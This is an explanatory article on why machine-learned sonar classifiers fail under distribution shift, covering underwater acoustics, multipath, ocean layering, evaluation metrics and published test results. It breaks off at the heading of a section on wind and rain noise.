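# Distribution shift in learned sonar classifiers: why they fail when the ocean changes and how they are tested

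## What does a learned sonar classifier do, and what is distribution shift?

Sonar uses sound to detect, locate and identify things under water, where sound carries much farther than light or radio. Navies use it to find submarines and mines, and civilian programmes use it to monitor shipping, fish and whales. Passive sonar picks up sound that a target makes, while active sonar sends out a pulse and analyses the echoes.

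For most of sonar's history, a trained person decided what a sound was. *How is sound used to find submarines?*, a page on the underwater acoustics education website DOSITS, describes operators who identify submarines by their propeller, engine and pump noise. This work is slow, costly and prone to error (Hummel, van der Mei and Bhulai, 2024, *A survey on machine learning in ship radiated noise*), so developers have tried to automate it. A learned classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign a sound or echo to a class, such as "tanker", "tug" or "background noise". Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels on the training recordings, so nobody has to write its rules by hand.

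That procedure does not guarantee good outputs on recordings of a different kind. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Some difference is normal at sea because the water, weather, seabed, equipment and ships all vary.

### From a ship's noise to a class label

According to Hummel and colleagues, a cargo ship's machinery makes noise at 20–1000 Hz, water flowing past its hull at 5–10 Hz, and its propeller at 50–150 Hz. Cavitation, the formation and collapse of bubbles at the propeller, accounts for 80–85% of the total noise. Measured at one metre, ship noise ranges from about 140 decibels for a small fishing vessel to about 195 for an oil tanker (underwater decibels are not comparable with those in air).

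The sound travels to a hydrophone, an underwater microphone, or more often to an array of them. It reaches each hydrophone at a slightly different time, and the differences reveal its direction, as DOSITS's *Hydrophone Arrays* explains. In beamforming, a processor delays and adds the hydrophone signals so that sound from one chosen direction lines up while noise from elsewhere partly cancels. This raises the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the wanted sound relative to the background, in decibels. The passive sonar equation keeps the account:

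SNR = source level − transmission loss − (noise level − array gain)

With a source of 165 dB, a loss of 70 dB on the way, noise of 90 dB and an array gain of 10 dB, the SNR is 15 dB. The ocean sets the loss and the noise level, and both can change within a day.

Software then turns the beam's output into a spectrogram. It cuts the recording into short windows, measures how strong each frequency is in each window, and lays the results side by side as a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other. *Improving Underwater Acoustic Classification Through Learnable Gabor Filter Convolution and Attention Mechanisms* (2025) calls this the most common approach, because it lets developers reuse neural networks designed for photographs.

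Spectrograms come in several types, and each keeps some cues and discards others. Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026), in *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, combine four of them in one system. Three of the four recur throughout the sonar literature:

- A log-Mel spectrogram groups frequencies into bands that widen towards the top, roughly as human hearing does, and takes the logarithm of the energy in each. It shows the overall shape of the spectrum. Hu and colleagues use 256 bands between 100 and 2000 Hz.
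- LOFAR (low-frequency analysis and recording) brings out steady tones. In the version Hu and colleagues use, the software subtracts the broadband background between 50 and 1000 Hz, so that the tones of rotating machinery remain as thin lines.
- DEMON (detection of envelope modulation on noise) picks up the propeller. Cavitation noise swells and fades as the blades turn. The software follows the loudness of a high band, here 800–3800 Hz, and computes how fast that loudness pulses, from 0.5 to 125 Hz. A four-bladed propeller turning twice a second gives a line at 2 Hz, the shaft rate, and another at 8 Hz, the blade rate.

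The neural network takes the spectrogram of a short clip and computes one score per class. The scores add up to one, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Hu and colleagues cut 33,770 five-second clips from the 609 recordings of cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs in DeepShip, a public dataset. One encounter, meaning one continuous passage of one target past a sensor, therefore yields dozens of similar clips. Putting clips of the same ship in both the training and test data (data leakage) inflates the test score.

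### From a pulse to "target" or "clutter"

Murphy and Hines write in *Temporal robustness of an automatic aural classifier* that active sonar is used because some targets are too quiet for passive sonar, but that in coastal waters echoes from the seabed then cause false alarms. Echoes like these, from rocks, wrecks, fish and other objects that are not targets, are called clutter.

*Evaluation of a Machine Learning Approach for Underwater Target Classification* (Kuijf, van Heteren and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical active sonar processing chain, run on simulated data at the Dutch research organisation TNO. The sonar sends a pulse whose frequency sweeps steadily. Beamforming sorts the returning sound by direction. A matched filter then slides a copy of the transmitted pulse along the recording and produces a peak wherever the two match. The time of each peak gives the distance to whatever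 reflected the pulse. Passive sonar has no transmitted pulse to use as a reference, as *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) notes.

In a simulation study by Kuijf and colleagues, one sonar pulse, or ping, produces a grid of 360 bearings by 102,400 range cells covering 15 km. The software removes the gradual change in background level with range, and a detector marks the points that still stand out. Around each point, the software cuts a snippet of 17 bearings by 1,053 range cells (17 degrees by about 154 metres). The classifier receives the snippet with its range and bearing, and returns a score for "target" against "clutter". The targets were air-filled steel spheres ten metres across, and the clutter was granite spheres of the same size. Echoes that the detector misses never reach the classifier and are not included in the study's scoring,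 so the classification score can be good even when many targets are missed.

### The received sound as an equation

Everything that happens between the ship and the spectrogram fits in one line:

y(t) = g(t) ∗ [ h(t) ∗ s(t) + n(t) ]

Here s(t) is the sound that leaves the ship, h(t) the ocean channel, n(t) the background noise, g(t) the response of the hydrophone and its electronics, and y(t) the recording. The sign ∗ stands for convolution. Convolving the source with the channel makes one copy of the sound for each route through the water, delays and weakens each copy by the amount for that route, and adds the copies together. *From Signals to Evidence* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form to synthesise ship noise, but without the sensor term and with a scaling factor on the signal. In active sonar, the pulse passes through the channel twice, with the target's response in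 between, and unwanted echoes add to the noise.

The arrival of one sound by several routes is called multipath. Its simplest case has two, one direct and one reflected from the surface. Domingos, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering*, write the resulting pressure at a single frequency as

p = exp(ikR₁)/R₁ − exp(ikR₂)/R₂

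where R₁ and R₂ are the lengths of the two paths and k is 2π times the frequency divided by the speed of sound. The minus sign appears because the surface inverts the wave. Whether the two terms add or cancel depends on the difference between R₁ and R₂, and so on the range and the two depths. Take a noise source 5 metres down and a hydrophone at 100 metres. At a horizontal distance of 130 metres the reflected sound arrives about 4 milliseconds late, and at 300 metres about 2 milliseconds late. The ship need only sail on for the pattern of strong and weak frequencies to change. Refraction in layered water bends the paths and alters h(t) further.

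A small invented example shows how this can defeat a classifier. Suppose that it separates tugs from cargo ships by a single number D, the level of a tone at 125 Hz minus the level of a tone at 250 Hz. In the training recordings, which contain only the direct path, tugs have D near +6 dB and cargo ships near −6 dB, so training places the decision boundary at zero. Now a tug passes through a channel with a second path, one that Hu and colleagues use in their simulated sea conditions:

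y(t) = s(t) + 0.6 s(t − 4 ms)

At 250 Hz, a delay of 4 milliseconds is exactly one cycle, so the copies line up and the tone grows by a factor of 1.6, or 4 dB. At 125 Hz, the same delay is half a cycle, so the second copy subtracts and the tone shrinks to 0.4 of its original strength, a loss of 8 dB. D falls by 12 dB, from +6 to −6, and the label changes to "cargo ship" even though the tug's own noise has not changed. If the delay then grows to 8 milliseconds while the tug still makes the same noise, both tones are 4 dB stronger than they would be without the second copy, so D returns to +6 and the label returns to "tug".

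A real classifier uses thousands of numbers instead of one, which makes it less fragile than this example but much harder to diagnose. In *UA-Bench*, Sun, An and colleagues (2026) note that a field recording provides only y(t), which mixes the effects of source and path, so an error is hard to trace to either. They therefore simulate recordings by sending one synthetic source, such as a cruise ship, through different modelled channels and storing each channel's settings.

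### Sorting the shifts

The equation gives a physical way to sort distribution shifts, by the term that changes.

| Kind of shift | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | h(t) | The same ferry at another range, in another season or over another seabed |
| Noise | n(t) | Wind, rain or distant shipping raises the background |
| Sensor | g(t) | A replacement hydrophone favours different frequencies |
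| Target population | s(t) | More tankers than before, or tugs with a new type of engine |
| Unseen class | s(t) | A type of vessel absent from the training data |

Channel and noise shifts together make up environment shift, in which the ocean changes but the targets stay the same. Several shifts can also occur at once. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026), which covers recognising underwater communication signals, includes simulation-to-real shift in its classification of shifts. This shift can involve every term at once because a simulator may have each of them slightly wrong.

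Machine-learning researchers sort shifts differently, by probabilities. Let X be the input, say a spectrogram, and Y its true class. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the usual definitions of three kinds of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, so inputs that used to be rare become common but still point to the same classes. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, as when a new port brings more tankers that sound like the old ones. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same, as would happen if an authority redefined which vessels count as tugs.

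Environment shift can change P(Y | X) as well as P(X), even though the ocean alters only the input, so it is not always covariate shift. In the tug example, with the 4-millisecond path in place, tugs give D near −6 and cargo ships near −18. A reading of −6 meant "cargo ship" in training and now means "tug", although nobody has redefined either class. Any correction that only gives more weight to the training examples most like the new data would then reinforce the error.

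Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, offer a better guide by asking what causes what. A model that identifies a biopsy-confirmed disease from a scan infers a cause from its effect, because the disease shapes the image. A sonar classifier does the same, because the type of ship shapes the sound. Castro and colleagues call it acquisition shift when, for example, a model trained on scans from a high-resolution research machine is given scans from an ordinary clinical one. The direct counterpart in sonar is a new hydrophone. A new ocean channel has the same kind of effect because it also lies between the class and the recording, so it changes P(X | Y), the way each class sounds.

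Classes absent from the training data need separate treatment. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls their appearance semantic shift and treats it as independent of changes that leave the class the same. A new type of ship can appear in familiar or unfamiliar water, and a known type can appear in unfamiliar water. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a classifier should make no prediction for a new class. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain. Its scores add up to one over the classes it knows, so a model trained on four types of merchant ship will label a submarine as one of those four.

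### Measuring performance

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that receive the correct label. For target against clutter, two other figures are more telling. The detection rate is the share of true targets that the classifier labels "target", and the false-alarm rate is the share of clutter that it labels "target". (Operators may also count false alarms per hour or per ping.)

If a classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, then among 1,000 echoes, 100 of them from targets, it raises 90 true alarms and 45 false ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 come from targets, it raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones. This change in the proportion of targets is an example of label shift. The detection and false-alarm rates are the same and accuracy stays near 95%, but the share of alarms that are true falls from two thirds to about 15%. Accuracy is also a poor measure here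 because a program that labelled every echo "clutter" would be 99% accurate in the second case without detecting any targets.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on a threshold, the score above which an echo counts as a target. Lowering the threshold detects more targets but also causes more false alarms from clutter. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of clutter. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

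AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when distribution shift makes a classifier miss more targets. Suppose three targets score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three pieces of clutter score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The target scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one target and one piece of clutter, so AUC is 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier finds two of the three targets. If a change in the water halves every score, AUC is still 0.89, but the classifier finds no targets at the same threshold. A crew works with one threshold at a time, so an AUC that stays the same in a new ocean is only partial evidence that the classifier still works.

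For unseen classes, Hu and colleagues use the H-score, 2AR/(A + R), where A is the share of clips from known classes that the system accepts and labels correctly, and R is the share of clips from unknown classes that it rejects. A system with A at 80% and R at 20% scores only 32%, so good performance on known classes cannot make up for accepting unknown ones. All these measures require true labels. Castro and colleagues point out that hospital data arriving after deployment have no labels, and labels are at least as hard to get at sea.

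### Why an analyst may cope where the model fails

A human analyst can work from cues that the channel does not change. In the tug example, the two tones changed in strength but stayed at 125 and 250 Hz, because fixed paths can strengthen a tone or wipe it out but do not change its frequency. The US ocean agency NOAA has published spectrograms of one of its ships, the *Ronald H. Brown*, approaching five hydrophone sites in the equatorial Pacific, and the spacing of the propeller's blade lines is generally consistent across all five. A Royal Navy course teaches analysts to use such regularities. They calculate shaft and blade rates, cylinder firing rates and gear ratios to work out whether a line comes from the engine, the shaft or an auxiliary machine. If one line fades, the rest may still fit only one kind of engine.

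A network could learn these relations too, but ordinary training does not require it to. It can rely on any feature that separates the training classes, including an accidental one. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik, 2025) notes that the background-noise class often used with DeepShip comes from a different source than the ship recordings, so a model can score well by telling the two recording set-ups apart instead of detecting ships. The analyst also knows things that are not in the clip, such as that there was a storm last night or that the hydrophone is new, and can answer "unknown".

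The direct evidence that people classify sonar sounds better than automated methods is old. Tucker and Brown (2005) said that experienced listeners performed better on brief sonar sounds. Brock, Gaumond and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory wrote in *Collaboratively Identifying and Referring to Sounds with Words and Phrases* (2014) that operators tended to be reliably better than automated methods. They also describe an experiment in which eleven people with no sonar experience judged how alike 19 echoes sounded. After the researchers excluded three outlying listeners, the target echoes formed a clear cluster, although nobody had told the listeners what the sounds were. These comparisons involve earlier algorithms, and they do not show how analysts compare with current networks when both face the same change in the ocean. Analysts also fail when noise hides the spectral lines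 they rely on.

Some developers try to build the analyst's reasoning into the model. Zhang and colleagues train a system to output the evidence, such as shaft frequency and machinery lines, before it identifies the vessel. It recognises four vessel types accurately, but so far it has been tested only on simulated recordings. General-purpose models lack this skill without further training. Sun and colleagues tested nine open audio-language models with no underwater training by having them choose among 13 classes of underwater signal. The best model was right 13.1% of the time, against 7.7% for guessing.

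## How do thermoclines and ocean layering change the sound a classifier receives?

Sound travels at different speeds at different depths, so it usually reaches a hydrophone along curved paths. A plot of speed against depth is called the sound speed profile. Together with the surface and the seabed, the profile determines which paths exist, how long the sound takes on each and how much of it arrives. When the profile changes, the channel h(t) changes too, and so does a ship's spectrogram, even if the ship makes the same noise.

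### What sets the speed of sound

Sound travels faster in warmer water, in saltier water and under higher pressure. A common approximation, by the acoustician Herman Medwin, is

c = 1449.2 + 4.6T − 0.055T² + 0.00029T³ + (1.34 − 0.01T)(S − 35) + 0.016z

where c is the speed in metres per second, T the temperature in °C, S the salinity in grams of salt per kilogram of water, and z the depth in metres, which stands in for pressure. Near the surface, at a typical salinity of 35, the formula gives 1,521.5 m/s at 20°C and 1,490.0 m/s at 10°C.

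At around 10°C, sound travels 3.6 m/s faster for each extra degree, 1.2 m/s faster for each extra gram of salt per kilogram of seawater, and 1.6 m/s faster for each extra 100 metres of depth. In the upper ocean, temperature usually matters most because it varies so much. A thermocline is a layer in which temperature falls quickly with depth, and sound speed falls with it. If the water cools from 20°C to 10°C over 50 metres, the cooling slows sound by 31.5 m/s, while the added pressure speeds it up by only 0.8 m/s. Salinity matters mainly near river mouths and melting ice. *Underwater Sound Propagation* explains that temperature is almost constant in the deep ocean, so pressure has the larger effect there.

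### How layers bend sound

When a wavefront enters slower water at a slant, the part that enters first slows first, and the front swings round. Sound therefore bends towards the slower water. Snell's law gives the amount. For flat layers,

cos θ / c = constant along the ray

where θ is the angle between the ray and the horizontal. Take a ray that is almost horizontal in water at 20°C and passes down into water at 10°C:

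cos θ = 1490.0 / 1521.5 = 0.979, so θ ≈ 12°

The sound now descends about 200 metres for every kilometre it travels. The final angle depends only on the sound speeds above and below the thermocline, so a gradual thermocline bends the sound to the same angle as a sharp one, but over a longer distance.

By the same law, a ray rising from the cold water at less than 12° cannot enter the warm layer and turns back down, because entering would require an angle whose cosine is greater than one. Steeper rays cross in both directions. Two hydrophones on one cable, one above the thermocline and one below it, can therefore receive different mixtures of paths from the same ship.

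### Ducts, shadow zones, convergence zones and internal waves

Wind often stirs the top of the ocean until its temperature is uniform. Only pressure then changes with depth, so sound travels slightly faster at the bottom of this mixed layer than at the top and bends gently upwards. It reflects off the surface, bends up again and stays in the layer, which acts as a surface duct. The duct holds only sound travelling close to the horizontal. Snell's law gives a limit of about 1.9° from the horizontal for sound that starts near the surface of a layer 50 metres thick. *Underwater Sound Propagation* gives 2° in its own example.

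A duct also has a lowest frequency that it can carry well, because long wavelengths do not fit inside it. The usual textbook formula for a layer of thickness D metres is

f ≈ 1500 / (0.008 D^(3/2))

A layer 50 metres deep has a cutoff near 530 Hz, and one 100 metres deep has a cutoff near 190 Hz. The cutoff is gradual, and sound leaks out faster the further its frequency lies below the cutoff. For a distant hydrophone in the layer, this filters out the bottom of the spectrogram. A steady 300 Hz tone from a cargo ship's machinery would reach the hydrophone through the deeper layer but might not through the shallower one. The band above 800 Hz, which DEMON uses to find the propeller, comes through both. A gale that deepens the layer overnight can therefore add lines to the ship's spectrogram even if the ship's own noise has not changed.

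Sound that leaves the source at a steeper angle escapes from the bottom of the duct and bends sharply down in the thermocline. A shadow zone, which no direct ray enters, lies between the trapped rays and the escaping ones. Some sound still reaches it by scattering, reflection from the seabed and diffraction, the spreading of waves around an edge. Diffraction carries low frequencies into the zone more readily than high ones. On a spectrogram recorded there, all of the ship's sound is faint, its weaker lines are lost in the background, and the upper part of the spectrum tends to be weakened most. The duct has roughly the opposite effect on the spectrum, so a log-Mel spectrogram could tilt one way for a hydrophone in the duct and the other way for one below it.

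In deep water, the sound that bent down eventually bends back up, because rising pressure increases its speed again. It turns upward at the depth where its speed matches the speed at which it was last horizontal. For sound from a surface at 20°C above deep water at 2°C, Medwin's formula puts that depth at roughly 4,000 metres, although the formula was designed only for depths up to 1,000 metres. For a surface at 10°C, it gives about 2,000 metres. If the sea is deep enough, the returning rays crowd together near the surface in a ring around the source called a convergence zone, typically 50 to 60 kilometres away and several kilometres wide. A ship that crosses a five-kilometre ring at 15 knots appears in the spectrogram for about 11 minutes and then fades. It can be louder there than at half the distance, so loudness is a poor guide to range. The water also absorbs some of the sound, especially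 at higher frequencies, so a distant ship sounds duller than a near one even where the rays focus. *Machine Learning for Classifying the Underwater Environment from Transmission Loss Data* (Donnelly, Tipping and colleagues, 2024) gives an absorption loss of about 3 dB over 50 kilometres at 1 kHz.

Thermoclines also move as internal waves travel along the boundary between warm and cold water. These waves behave like surface waves but travel more slowly, and they can raise and lower a thermocline by metres or tens of metres over minutes to hours. As they pass, sound paths change length, and some appear or disappear. Even if a ship's tones are steady, they strengthen and fade on the spectrogram, at different times for different frequencies. These changes are far too slow to be mistaken for a propeller's beat, which DEMON analysis is used to find at 0.5 Hz and above, but they can make clips from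 the same encounter look like clips from different ships.

### What a second path does to the whole spectrum

The channel in the earlier tug example, with a second arrival 4 milliseconds late at 0.6 of the amplitude, acts on every frequency and not only on the tug's two tones. It multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by

|H(f)| = √(1 + 0.6² + 2 × 0.6 × cos(2πfτ)), with τ = 0.004 seconds

The cosine is −1 when the delay equals a half cycle, one and a half cycles, two and a half cycles and so on, which produces notches 8 dB deep at 125, 375 and 625 Hz. The peaks halfway between them, at 250 and 500 Hz, add 4 dB. This pattern forms a comb across the spectrum, with notches 250 Hz apart (one divided by the delay).

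Such a comb can erase a feature. Suppose a distant ship's engine makes a tone at 375 Hz that would arrive 6 dB above the sea noise. The notch lowers the tone to 2 dB below that noise, so it nearly disappears. The sea noise stays at the same level because it did not travel along the same two paths. If the ship is so close that its own broadband noise forms the background, the notch lowers the tone and the background together, and the tone still stands out.

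A comb can also resemble the evenly spaced lines that machinery and propellers make. A reflection from the seabed that travels 188 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 125 milliseconds later and leaves peaks 8 Hz apart, the same spacing as the blade lines of a four-bladed propeller turning twice a second. The comb's peaks are broader than propeller lines and slide in frequency as the ship moves, so a fine spectrogram of a long recording separates the two, but a coarse spectrogram of one five-second clip may not.

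The water's layering alters the comb mainly by changing the paths the sound takes. A strong thermocline can bend both the direct sound and the surface reflection into the seabed before they reach a distant hydrophone. The sound that does arrive has bounced off the bottom, so it has different delays and notches. The change in sound speed alone has little effect. If sound travels 2% slower along both paths, the delay grows from 4 to 4.08 milliseconds, and the notch at 625 Hz moves by 12 Hz.

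Domingos and colleagues built a filter to remove the comb and tested a ship classifier with and without it, keeping each recording entirely in either the training or the test data. Replacing the original spectrograms with filtered ones slightly lowered the classifier's score, while using both slightly raised it. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which guessing gets about 0 and perfect labelling gets 100. On DeepShip, the network scored 66.5 with the original spectrograms, 65.6 with the filtered ones and 67.8 with both. On VTUAD v2, a set of ten vessel types from the same strait, the scores were 51.5, 50.6 and 52.4.

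Removing the interference did not help by itself. Domingos and colleagues explain that the interference pattern also depends on the source's depth, and so indirectly on a ship's draught and size, which help to identify its type. The filter revealed engine lines but removed that information. If this explanation is right, a network can learn to estimate a ship's size from the interference pattern, and a new sound speed profile can make that estimate wrong.

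### Networks tested on an unfamiliar profile

A group of American universities and laboratories ran the most detailed experiments on a changed sound-speed profile, using data from the New England Mud Patch, a muddy stretch of continental shelf about 75 metres deep. Their neural networks estimate where a sound source is and what kind of seabed lies beneath it, but do not identify types of ship.

Neilsen, Escobar-Amado and Acree (2021), in *Learning location and seabed type from a moving mid-frequency source*, studied five tones between 2 and 4 kHz from a towed source, received on a vertical line of 16 hydrophones. Their network uses the strength of each tone on each hydrophone over about 74 minutes to estimate the source's depth, its speed, its closest distance and which of four seabeds, from deep mud to sand, is present. Labelled recordings were too scarce for training, so they simulated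 6,600 examples from three measured profiles, the four seabeds and many source positions. They compared six versions of the network, training each 20 times because random starting values affect the result.

On held-out simulations from the same three profiles, all six versions identified the seabed correctly over 99% of the time, with errors below 5% for the other quantities. The team then changed the water conditions in four tests. The training profiles bent sound slightly upwards. Test A kept the slope of those profiles but shifted the speeds a little, test B used a single uniform speed and varied the water depth by up to half a metre, test C used three other uniform speeds, and test D used profiles that bend sound downwards. The average errors for the four versions that estimated everything together were roughly as follows.

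| Quantity | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 10% | 10% | 10% | over 30% |
| Source speed | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Source depth | 20% | 25% | 40% | 40% |

Seabed classification accuracy fell to between 70% and 90% in tests A, C and D. Estimates of source depth got worse by the most and tended to be too shallow. In shallow water, sound travels as a set of patterns called modes, each strong at some depths and weak at others. A change in the profile reshapes these patterns, so a network that learned to estimate depth from the old patterns makes a consistent error. Source speed mainly affects how fast the sound levels change with time, and estimates of it were much less degraded.

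The same bias appeared at sea, where the source was 45 metres down and moving at 3 knots. The networks that estimated everything together got the speed about right but put the depth at about 30 to 40 metres. The profile may not be the only cause, since the real seabed also differed from the simulated ones and the source transmitted in ten-second bursts that the team had to smooth into a continuous signal.

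A second experiment used ship noise, which brings it closer to passive classification. In *Seabed classification from merchant ship-radiated noise*, Escobar-Amado, Neilsen and Castro-Correa (2021) classified the seabed as one of 34 types from one hydrophone's 20-minute spectrogram of a passing merchant ship, covering 360 to 1100 Hz. They simulated 137,700 spectrograms by combining ten measured profiles with the 34 seabeds and 405 combinations of ship distance, speed and source depth. They trained six networks on these spectrograms, then tested them on water that was absent from training. The table gives results for four of the six. The validation column shows average accuracy on held-out examples from the training profiles, and the other columns show median accuracy across the seabed types. Where a cell has two figures, they come from separate tests.

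| Network | Validation | All speeds shifted by 10 m/s | Water 3 m deeper; 3 m shallower | Profile that bends sound down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5-UD, five convolutional layers | 99.99% | 97.8%; 98.2% | 82.4%; 92.1% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-18, 18 layers | 99.96% | 95.6%; 94.8% | 83.0%; 84.4% | 48.6% |
| HalfAlexNet, five convolutional layers | 97.15% | 90.2%; 89.6% | 81.5%; 79.4% | 30.1% |
| Selkie3 (1D), three convolutional layers | 99.15% | 82.1%; 75.4% | 57.7%; 56.1% | 10.3% |

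Shifting the sound speed by 10 m/s at every depth reduced the better networks' accuracy only slightly. By Snell's law, rays bend according to the ratio of speeds at different depths, and a uniform shift hardly alters that ratio. The downward-bending profile changes the direction in which the rays curve, and it roughly halved even the best network's accuracy. The networks still did better than the 3% expected from guessing among 34 seabeds, and they generally confused seabeds that were similar. The shape of the sound-speed profile would therefore be the right measure of how unfamiliar the water is, and an average temperature would be of little use.

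The validation scores were also a poor guide to choosing a network. Selkie3 (1D) beat HalfAlexNet in validation, 99.15% to 97.15%, but HalfAlexNet was about three times as accurate on the hardest test. Selkie3 (1D) treats each frequency as a separate channel, so it loses some of the relation between neighbouring frequencies. A version of the same network with two-dimensional input kept that relation and reached 39.9%.

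The six networks did well on 69 real recordings from 51 identified ships. Over 94% of their predictions were mud-over-sand seabeds that earlier surveys had inferred in the same area. But the training profiles came from the same experiment as the recordings, so the networks were tested only in familiar water. Escobar-Amado and colleagues conclude that substantially different water would require new networks trained on simulations that include it.

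Some networks are less affected by a changed sound speed profile. *Towards Robust Data-Driven Underwater Acoustic Localization* (2023) describes a network that locates a source from the signals at four receivers. Its error grew gradually when the simulated test environment had a different profile from the training environment. The effect of a changed profile depends on the task, the input and the size of the change.

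### Does the same happen to ship and whale classifiers?

The percentages above do not carry over to ship classification. A seabed classifier has to use the channel's effects, because the seabed affects the recording only through h(t). A ship classifier ideally ignores those effects and identifies the source, and it can use the frequencies of tones, which the profile does not change. But the profile still changes an ordinary ship spectrogram enough for a good network to mistake one seabed for another. A ship classifier that relies on the overall shape of the spectrum or on interference patterns has to handle these changes.

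In *A scheme to analyze the influence of ocean sound propagation*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to analyse how propagation affects ship-type classification. They write that changes in the sea over time, place and frequency severely affect the recognition of passive sonar targets. An earlier paper by Das, Kumar and Bahl, *Study of feature discrimination effects due to time varying channel*, examined how a changing channel distorts the spectral features that vessel classifiers used before deep learning. Elsborg and colleagues report that current ship classifiers can be nearly perfect when training and test conditions match, but that accuracy drops by more than ten percentage points when the distance or the shape of the seabed changes. These changes affect more of the channel than the sound-speed profile, so the result does not isolate the profile's effect.

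By contrast, Hines and Binder's *Quantifying the Effects of Propagation on Classification of Cetacean Vocalizations* (2014) found that simulated propagation caused no errors in a classifier that separates bowhead from humpback calls. The classifier uses five features modelled on human hearing, such as the length of the call and how quickly it dies away. Hines and Binder trained it on calls that had travelled no distance, then tested it on synthetic calls as they would sound after travelling 5, 10 and 20 kilometres through water 72 metres deep, with a sound speed profile measured in the Gulf of Mexico. When they played calls through the real sea, results at 20 kilometres were little better than chance, but the calls there were so faint that listeners could not hear them in the noise.

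For those features, loss of SNR probably did more harm than multipath distortion. The result is limited because Hines and Binder used one profile over a flat seabed and changed only the distance. A whale call also has a measurable length, which changes little if echoes follow within a few milliseconds, but a ship's continuous noise has no such feature.

Some classifiers depend on layering by design. In *Surface and underwater target classification under limited sample sizes*, Miao, Fu and Wang built a network that uses the vertical structure of the sound field to separate surface vessels from underwater ones in shallow water with a thermocline. That structure can be informative because the thermocline shapes it. The structure would be different in water that winter storms have mixed from top to bottom, so the network would need to be tested again there.

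### How a training archive ages

Donnelly and colleagues modelled one location on the continental shelf north-west of Britain in three months of 2018. In January, sound speed varied by about 3 m/s from top to bottom and rose with depth, so sound bent gently upwards. In July, it varied by about 20 m/s and fell with depth, so sound bent downwards. By Snell's law, the July profile can turn a horizontal ray downwards by about 9°. In October, sound speed varied by about 5 m/s, and the slope of the profile changed at 60 metres.

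The team computed how much sound at about 1 kHz would remain at distances up to 50 kilometres over seabeds with low, moderate or high absorption. July over an absorbent seabed was the exception, with losses that always exceeded 90 dB beyond about 10 kilometres, because the July profile repeatedly sends sound into the mud. In the passive sonar equation worked earlier, raising the loss from 70 dB to 90 dB lowers the SNR from 15 dB to −5 dB. A ship that is easy to classify in January could therefore be inaudible at the same distance in July.

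The seasons also change sound loss in a recognisable way. A statistical model used the curve of loss against distance to distinguish the nine combinations of profile and seabed with 93% accuracy. Its test profiles came from the same two-day periods as its training profiles, so this does not show that it would recognise July profiles from another year.

Two of the New England tests, in effect, took networks trained in late-winter conditions and applied them to summer conditions. Escobar-Amado and colleagues recorded their ships in March and April, when the profiles bent sound slightly upwards. Their hardest test, and test D of Neilsen and colleagues, used profiles that bend sound down, as the Scottish shelf's does in July.

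Widely used archives cover only part of this variation. DeepShip and VTUAD come from hydrophones about 145 metres down in the Strait of Georgia, near Vancouver, and include only ships within 2 kilometres, so neither contains a ship heard across a convergence zone. For the waters off Vancouver, *A Physics-Guided Probabilistic Surrogate Modeling Framework for Digital Twins* (2025) uses different measured profiles for summer, for winter, and for spring and autumn combined, so a classifier may receive sound through several kinds of water even in one place. Simulated archives can have similar gaps. Sun and colleagues drew the profiles for their benchmark from 100 annual averages along a 15-kilometre line in the South China Sea, and annual averages smooth out seasonal differences.

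Checking an archive against today's water requires today's sound-speed profile. Ships and buoys can measure it, but only where they are. *A Multimodal Data Fusion Generative Adversarial Network* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates sound speeds over a region without new underwater measurements, partly from sea surface temperature. Such an estimate could show that a season has changed, but it is less likely to catch an internal wave that passes in half an hour.

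Ocean warming changes sound speed more slowly than the seasons do. At 10°C, a warming of 0.2°C over a decade would raise sound speed by about 0.7 m/s, whereas the spread of speeds on the Scottish shelf grew by 17 m/s between January and July. If the whole water column warmed equally, the New England tests suggest that a good network would be barely affected, since it tolerated a uniform shift of 10 m/s. But the surface generally warms faster than the deep water, which steepens the profile. Warming the surface from 20°C to 21°C also makes the turning depth for a convergence zone about 170 metres deeper, so the zone may disappear where the sea is only just deep enough.

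Warming can also change the timing of seasonal layering. If the summer thermocline forms earlier or lasts longer, a model trained on May recordings from twenty years ago may now be used in May conditions that were then typical of June. This argument is based on physics, not on a test of one classifier across decades. If an archive is only a few years old, the seasons it lacks are likely to matter far more than the warming since it was recorded.

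## How do wind, waves and distance lower its accuracy?

Wind and rain add noise, the n(t) term of the earlier equation. Wind also creates waves and bubbles, which alter the channel h(t). Distance weakens the ship's sound but not the noise.

### Noise from wind and rain

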